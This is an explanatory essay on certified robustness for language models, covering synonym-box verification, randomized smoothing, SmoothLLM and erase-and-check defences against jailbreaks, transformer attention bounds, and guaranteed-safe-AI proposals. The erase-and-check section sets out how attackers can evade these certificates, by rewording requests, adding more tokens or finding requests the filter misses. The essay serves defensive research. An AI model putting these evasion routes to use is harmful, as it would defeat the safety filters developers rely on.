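Language models use learned vectors, called *embeddings*, which tend to place related words closer together. But the vectors of real tokens are still isolated points. GPT-2 (2019) has about 50,000 of them in 768 dimensions. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) certify small language models in ℓ∞ balls around the embedded text, with radii of about 0.001 to 0.002. By their calibration, these radii are 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest replacement token, so such a ball normally contains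 no text except the original.

### Synonyms and boxes of paraphrases

A more natural set of edits lets each word be replaced by a synonym from a permitted list. With four synonyms per word, a 20-word sentence has 5²⁰ versions, or about 95 trillion, so a verifier cannot try them all. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead take the convex hull of the synonyms' embeddings at each position and combine the hulls. A proof for this set covers every combination of synonyms, but the set also contains points that match no word, so the proof can fail even when every real sentence gets the same answer. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) applies verification under synonym substitution to gender bias and the detection of toxic text.

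Certifying that a prediction is robust to synonym substitution is often impossible, because the substitution does change the prediction. When Ladner and Althoff replaced a single word with a synonym from WordNet, a standard dictionary database, the model's predicted next token changed in 21% of cases. Some of these changes may be legitimate, since a synonym list ignores context. For example, "difficult" can replace "hard" in "a hard question" but not in "a hard surface".

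The verification competition has a text benchmark, safeNLP, that uses paraphrases of whole sentences. Ladner and colleagues report that its designers started with two sets of sentences, one of questions about whether the user is talking to a robot and one of medical queries. The designers altered each sentence by changing characters and words and by having a language model rephrase it. Sentence-BERT, an existing network, turned every version into an embedding, which the benchmark represents with 30 numbers. The verifier must prove that a classifier with one hidden layer of 128 units gives the right class everywhere in the smallest box around these points.

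This takes little compute to check. In 2026, with 20 seconds per box, α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 boxes, about 60% of them by finding a counterexample. But a counterexample may not correspond to any sentence. A box around two paraphrases at (0, 0) and (1, 1) also contains (0, 1) and (1, 0), and a box in 30 dimensions has over a billion corners.

The proof also covers only the computation after Sentence-BERT, so it doesn't establish where the embedding of a new paraphrase will be. A deployed system could compute that embedding and check whether it lies in a verified box, but a sentence with a different meaning might lie in the box too.

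### Hiding or changing random parts of the text

Randomized smoothing can work for text if the noise hides tokens at random. Suppose a classifier labels many copies of a 20-token sentence, each showing only five randomly chosen tokens, and the smoothed answer is the most common label. Replacing one token can affect only the 25% of copies that show it, so a class with more than 75% of the vote keeps its majority whatever the new token is. Two replaced tokens affect 45% of copies, so the class needs about 95% of the vote. Three affect 60%, so even a unanimous vote can't be certified. As with images, estimating the vote takes many runs of the model per input.

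*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) adapts this idea to language models. The method blocks the model's access to random tokens without deleting them, so the remaining tokens keep their positions. *CertMoE* (2026) develops smoothing for mixture-of-experts models, which process each token with only some of their components.

A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) credits SmoothLLM with the first formal certificate against jailbreaks. SmoothLLM changes random characters in several copies of the prompt, runs the model on each, and uses the majority result. Its certificate, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states formally, assumes that the attacker's added text stops working once k of its characters change.

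The guarantee depends heavily on k. Suppose the attacker's text makes up half of a 200-character prompt, and SmoothLLM changes 20 characters in each of ten copies. If k is 5, the attack fails on 99.6% of copies, and the defence almost always works. If k is 12, the attack fails on only 24% of copies, and has a 7% chance of failing on at least five of the ten. An attack in ordinary language that survives typing errors could have a much larger k. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* relaxes the assumption by letting the attack survive k changes with a small probability, and fits its bounds to data. This is more realistic, but it still requires an assumption about how the attack behaves, which an ℓp certificate does not.

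Other certificates cover non-adversarial changes to the input. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) considers random changes to prompts. Its method can certify unmodified models on certain tasks "to a limited extent", and the paper describes the guarantees as conservative.

### Checking shortened versions of a prompt

Jailbreaks often add text to a harmful request, and the addition can be longer than the request. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduces *erase-and-check*, which tries to undo the addition by deleting up to d tokens in every way the threat model requires. The method runs a filter on the full prompt and on each shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

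If an attacker has added at most d tokens to a request P, one of the shortened versions that erase-and-check tests is P itself. If the filter classifies P as harmful, erase-and-check must reject the altered prompt. The filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful requests is therefore a lower bound on the accuracy of erase-and-check under any permitted attack.

The number of texts to check depends on where the attacker may add tokens. The third column below gives this number for a 30-token prompt with d = 6. The last two columns give measured results on safe prompts for DistilBERT, a small language model that Kumar and colleagues trained as a filter.

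| Added tokens | Deletions to try | Texts to check | Safe prompts accepted | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the end | Last 1 to d tokens | 7 | At least 98% (d up to 30) | – |
| One block anywhere | Every block of up to d tokens | 166 | 98.3% (d = 30) | 0.30 s |
| Scattered anywhere | Every set of up to d tokens | 768,212 | 99.2% (d = 6) | 28 s |

The certified accuracy is the same in all three cases. It was 100% for DistilBERT on 120 harmful requests and 92% for Llama 2, a general language model prompted to act as the filter, on 520. Without erase-and-check, an automated attack that added 12 tokens reduced DistilBERT's detection rate to zero. Checking a random 30% of the shortened versions took less computation and detected over 90% of attacked prompts, but without a guarantee.

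Kumar and colleagues also report much better guarantees than smoothing gives. The masking example shows why. If an attacker adds 20 tokens to a 20-token request and each copy shows five of the 40, about 98% of copies contain at least one of the attacker's tokens.

The guarantee covers only attacks that add at most d tokens to a request, so it does not mean that 92% of all attacks fail. An attacker can avoid it by rewording the request or adding more tokens. An attacker can also look for a request that the filter misses unaltered, and Llama 2 missed about one in twelve. Even the perfect score on 120 requests is statistically compatible with an error rate of up to 2.5%, and those requests came from the same collection as the training examples.

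### Why attention is hard to bound

The certificates for masking and erasing treat the model as a black box. A verifier that analyzes the model itself has to bound *attention*, the operation by which a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, combines information from different tokens. For each token i, the model computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, and then

$$s_{ij}=\frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_l e^{q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt d}},\qquad \text{output}_i=\sum_j s_{ij}\,v_j,$$

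where d is the length of the query vector.

A ReLU takes a single number as input, so two lines can bound its output from above and below, but attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. Suppose a query is 1 + t and a key is 1 − t, with t between −0.5 and 0.5. Their product is 1 − t², which lies between 0.75 and 1. Bounding the two factors separately gives a range of 0.25 to 2.25 for the product, which is eight times as wide. The attention weights $s_{ij}$ then multiply the values, which also vary, and the next layer starts from the enlarged ranges.

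The division also couples all the tokens. Suppose three weights lie in [0.5, 0.7], [0.2, 0.5] and [0.1, 0.3]. Because the weights add up to 1 and the third is at least 0.1, the second is at most 0.4 when the first is 0.5, even though their separate ranges would allow both to be 0.5. Zhang and colleagues use the constraint on the sum to prove which token receives the most attention.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues identified both difficulties in *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) and built the first verifier for these networks, which gives much tighter bounds than plain intervals do. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) reported only two known lines of work on the problem, both on classifying the sentiment of text. Researchers are still improving the basic bounding step. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues propose adjustable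 linear bounds for the products of queries and keys.

### How large a transformer can a verifier handle?

The vision transformers in the 2026 competition have two or three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. They classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and use a simpler kind of normalization than transformers usually do. The ℓ∞ radius is only 1/255, yet most of the points that α,β-CROWN failed to score were on this benchmark. Another benchmark includes vision transformers among its networks, which have 500,000 to 68 million parameters but only five inputs.

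GPT-2's smallest version has 124 million parameters, over 1,600 times as many as the larger of the competition's two vision transformers. Zhang and colleagues report the first end-to-end verification of its output, and a certification rate of 41% for a version with 355 million parameters, at about 45 minutes per sample. The bounds for the first layer's attention pattern are fully analytical. Beyond that layer, the method relies on a sampled estimate of the error from treating the network as linear, multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2, although Zhang and colleagues call all their results sound.

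CLEVER has the same weakness. On a small test transformer, the estimate was at most 1.33% of the error bound that Zhang and colleagues could prove, so even twice the estimate would be more than 35 times smaller than the bound. Their attacks found no counterexample in 450 trials, which supports the results but does not certify them.

Ladner and Althoff say that verifiers do not yet scale to a full language model. They check, one layer at a time, whether simpler networks that researchers use to interpret GPT-2 stay close to the original under synonym changes. Extending this check to the whole model would require each block's possible outputs to fit inside the set verified for the next block. At layer 6, the sets they used were about five times too small.

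Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, point out that standard verifiers must keep all weights and relaxation coefficients on one graphics card. They adapt methods used to split large models across several cards during training. The developers of NeuralSAT have proposed ZonoGPT, a way of representing sets of values intended for large GPT models. More memory alone will not help if the bounds become too loose after a few layers.

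### From one token to a whole answer

Most of these certificates cover one class or one predicted token, but a language model generates long answers in which each token depends on those before it. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), which deals with tampered training data, explains that a certificate for the tenth token assumes the first nine are fixed, so it no longer applies if an attacker can change any of them. If each token independently had a 99% chance of being certifiable, a 100-token answer would have a 37% chance of being certifiable in full.

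Requiring identical text is also stricter than most users need, since many wordings are equally good. A weaker requirement, such as "the answer keeps its meaning," would need a mathematical definition of meaning.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof for systems that compare a text's embedding with those of stored documents. If a paraphrase moves the embedding by at most R in ℓ2, its similarity to any document of unit length changes by at most R, by the same inequality that gives the dual norm. The proof assumes that the paraphrase has the same meaning as the original text and does not verify this.

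### Robustness certificates and guaranteed safe AI

A certificate that an output stays unchanged under certain edits is much weaker than a proof that a system is safe. If a model answers a dangerous request, the certificate guarantees that it will also answer the edited versions. Erase-and-check comes closer because it guarantees rejection rather than just an unchanged output, but only for requests that its filter already recognizes as harmful.

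*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a more ambitious programme with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. In an ℓp certificate, the ball serves as the world model, and the specification is that the class does not change within it. Robustness research has thus mostly developed the verifier, using very simple world models and specifications.

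Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to mathematical models, and that nobody can model the physical world precisely enough to rule out the most serious threats. The evidence on input robustness supports part of this argument. Even for handwritten digits, people would label some images inside the standard ball differently from the original. For text, no formula defines "same meaning" or "harmful request", and a better verifier would not provide one.

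The scaling problem is a weaker argument against the research programme because a guarantee need not come from analyzing the language model's weights. If a model writes a computer program together with a proof that the program meets its specification, a small checker can test the proof without analyzing the model. Ladner and Althoff already used AI tools to write their own proofs in the formal proof language Lean. This approach works for tasks where people can specify what the program must do, but it offers much less for open-ended conversation, where it is hard to specify which answers are acceptable.
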